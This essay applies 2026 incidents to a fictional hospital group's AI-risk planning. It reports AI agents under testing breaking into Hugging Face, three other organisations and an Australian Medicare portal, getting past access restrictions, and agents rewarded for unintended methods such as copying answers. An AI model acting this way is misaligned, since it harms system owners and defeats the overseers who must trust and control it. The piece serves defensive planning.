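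| A national cyber agency warns that AI is leaving less time to patch | Patch internet-facing systems within three days | June, with the New Zealand guidance |
| An AI agent enters another organisation's live systems without permission | Cut the group's own agent back to the access it needs | July, when OpenAI identified its models as the intruders at Hugging Face |

All three signals occurred within about four months. By August the operations director would have spent the reserve and be doing most of what the security director had proposed in January. Triggers save money when the capability is some way off, but when it is close they mainly delay work the group should already have started, and the person in charge has to keep writing new triggers.

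### Whether organisations have changed their plans

Organisations may not have followed this advice. The best evidence that practice has changed comes from the World Economic Forum's survey for its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*. According to ADMIN Magazine's *AI-Related Vulnerabilities Cited as Fastest-Growing Cybersecurity Risk in WEF Report*, 64% of organisations had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them, up from 37% a year earlier. That is a large increase, even if some respondents overstated their processes.

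The result doesn't measure planning for AGI. An organisation could check every chatbot it buys without ever discussing a machine more capable than its staff. The hospital group could count itself among the 64% just because its buyers fill in a form.

Other evidence suggests that many organisations lack basic security. Insurance Business' *Months, not years away* cites a New Zealand government document from February 2026, in which 80% of private-sector experts said their organisations lacked basic cyber hygiene for operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment. In a hospital, these computers could control ventilation and the oxygen supply. A board in that position would gain more from securing those systems than from choosing between theories of AI.

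Insurers and courts may give organisations a stronger reason to act. Insurance Business' *Five Eyes warn AI is shrinking the window to act on cyber* argues that official guidance creates a record of what counts as reasonable care, which courts or regulators could use to judge a policyholder after a loss. If so, a hospital that ignored old software might have trouble defending its conduct. It would be much harder to fault a hospital for having no AGI plan, because the New Zealand action plan doesn't ask for one.

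### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the system reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, hired outside specialists and reported the incident to the police.

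At that point Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents had been taking a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company's technical report, published on 26 August. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity by agents, but the people on call let the test continue. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents accessing the internet without permission. The agents eventually ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code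 repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

Hugging Face's response didn't depend on who or what the intruder was. Its staff would have closed the same entry points and replaced the same credentials after an attack by a criminal gang. The company did change its alerts, however, so that a serious one now reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week. The hospital group could copy this at once, and it would help because hospital computing departments are often closed at weekends.

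### A supplier that refuses to help

During the investigation, Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder using leading commercial AI models over the internet, but the suppliers' safety filters blocked the requests. The evidence contained real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Few plans would have included this problem. The company switched to an openly available model on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Using its own machines also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

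Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. This is sound advice for a company with many AI engineers, but following it would probably be too expensive for a regional hospital group. The group could instead hire an incident response firm in advance and ask which models it would use and whether it had tested them on real attack data. This is compatible with New Zealand's advice that government bodies don't need the most advanced models, since an organisation can keep most intruders out with ordinary security measures and still need specialist help if one gets in.

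The same weakness affects ordinary suppliers. BAE Systems gives the example of Synnovis, which analyses samples for hospitals. A ransomware attack on Synnovis disrupted thousands of National Health Service appointments. Even a hospital whose own security was perfect would have had to cope without results. The invented group's manual fallback should therefore cover a day without its laboratory and a day when the supplier of its AI agent has withdrawn or restricted the agent.

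### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, and it found that its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the earliest incident happened in April, the review began on 23 July, and Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July. The models had wrongly treated the real systems as part of a simulation.

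Good Morning America's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations on their own* (2026) says that none of the victims had noticed the intrusions, whereas State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* says that two of the three had not. In both accounts, at least two organisations learned of the intrusion from Anthropic, the company that had made the intruding model. They learned only because Anthropic went looking, which it says it did in response to OpenAI's incident.

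An organisation can't rely on getting such a phone call. The invented hospital group would need staff or software to notice unusual activity on its own network, and records going back far enough to work out what happened if somebody alerted it three months later. Many organisations delete these records within three months to save space.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case shows most clearly how long news of a breach can take to arrive. Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, had a website where researchers could look up statistics. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the site's restrictions and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says it may be the first known case of an AI agent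 hacking a government website.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out, in order, the government emails that a minister later released to parliament. These emails make it possible to divide the delay into parts.

| Period in 2026 | Length | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had yet to record the breach, or recorded it at some point in this period |
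| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI had recorded the breach but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI had emailed Services Australia, but the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not know |

OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours, until the cyber security team made its daily check of the inbox. The team began to confirm the flaw after the weekend. The agency reported the matter to the government's cyber security centre on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September, Australian time.

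Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay and asked why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to establish more facts first but should have spoken up much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

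The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact in this case "relatively minor", and the minister responsible asked for the data to be moved from the old portal to a better-protected government site, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government also set up a taskforce and is considering a law that would require companies to report AI-related security incidents.

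A hospital group can shorten only the last of the three delays by itself. It could have somebody check the security inbox every few hours, including at weekends, and it could decide in advance who rings the chief executive. The first two delays were OpenAI's, and the group can't fix them by contract because it has no contract with a stranger whose agent ends up on its website. Compulsory reporting is therefore more useful to hospitals than it might appear from a debate about regulating AI companies.

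### How the three plans would have fared

The hospital group's waiting-times website is much like the Medicare portal, so the directors can ask how well their plans would have protected it by 19 June. Under the attacker plan, the security director ranks systems by what a criminal could steal or hold to ransom. He would probably have left the website until last because it contains no patient records or payment details. That ranking makes sense for criminals, but the agent in Australia was looking for statistics.

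The date plan would have failed. The website would have stayed online until around 2031, because the strategy director expected nothing unusual before then.

The trigger plan does best, though with some luck. New Zealand's agency cited Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview on 23 April, so the report would have triggered the order to take unneeded systems off the internet by then. That would have left eight weeks to act. But if the operations director had decided that researchers needed the website, it would have stayed online.

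Her third trigger would have come too late, because it depended on news of an AI agent entering another organisation's systems. The public first connected such an intrusion to OpenAI on 21 July. By then the Medicare breach was a month old, and the first of Anthropic's incidents had happened in April. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) reports that in July the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, urged organisations to take care with AI agents because of what had happened at Hugging Face. At that time the government still didn't know about the agent in its own health portal.

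The AGI council's idea of cybersecurity as an early indicator has a problem, because incidents can reveal a capability only after somebody detects them, traces them to an AI system and tells the public. A month without reported incidents may mean that none occurred or that nobody looked. The operations director would do better to rely on test results, which developers can publish before a model does any damage, and to use incidents as confirmation.

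### Two readings of the same events

Critics of the AGI framing can fairly say that no organisation needed it to prepare for these events, because retiring old systems, responding to alerts and reading the security inbox were good advice before chatbots existed. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the cyber security advisory firm IANS, emphasises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. The Medicare portal was an old system, and Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated".

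The other reading starts from the lack of an attacker, since nobody told the agent in Australia to break into anything. Albanese complained that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", which is roughly what people who worry about AGI have long expected of a capable system with a goal. *Horizon 2*, from the charity Good Ancestors, had warned the Australian government in August 2025 about "unauthorised agent actions", in which an AI agent competently pursues an unintended goal and exceeds its authority. Its example was an agent that breaks into confidential databases to do the market research it was assigned. The Medicare agent did something very similar ten months later.

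Good Ancestors made this prediction in a document where it also told the government to consider that AGI could arrive during the life of its cyber security strategy. More than 93% of the 64 experts the charity surveyed considered Australia's measures against loss of control inadequate. But the charity listed unauthorised actions and loss of control as separate threats, and its market research example doesn't require AGI. The experts also thought other threats, unreliable agents and the misuse of openly available models, were more likely to cause harm. The document gives more support for considering AI systems that exceed their authority than for any particular AGI date.

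OpenAI's own findings support this reading. The company concluded that the Hugging Face breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios reports that in some training runs, agents had received rewards after using methods their developers didn't intend, including one agent that copied the answer it was supposed to work out. Stuart Russell worries about machines with subtly wrong goals, and this is a small, real example. Better alerts at OpenAI would have caught the agents sooner but wouldn't have changed what the agents had learned to do.

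The incidents don't show that AGI is near. Hugging Face detected its intruder and removed it. At least three other organisations noticed nothing until a developer told them, but an intruder doesn't have to be AGI to go unnoticed on a poorly monitored network. A system can also exceed its authority without being able to do most human work. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting on AGI preferred to focus on particular abilities, such as operating autonomously for long periods.

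The hospital group's choice between these readings matters most for its own AI agent. If the incidents were only security failures, the group should keep intruders out and otherwise carry on. If they were also alignment failures, an agent the group deliberately let in could cause the same trouble, and the security director's plan doesn't cover that. Before letting the agent order medicines, for example, staff could run it in a copy of the system, deny it access to something it needs, and see whether it stops and asks or looks for a way around the restriction.

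The operations director, whose existing triggers have all been met, could also take new ones from the debate about AGI. She might choose a confirmed case, outside a test, of an AI agent hiding its actions from its supervisors or working around an attempt to shut it down. If either happened, the group would disconnect its own agent until the supplier could explain why it wouldn't do the same, and the staff who had practised doing the rotas and orders by hand would take over.
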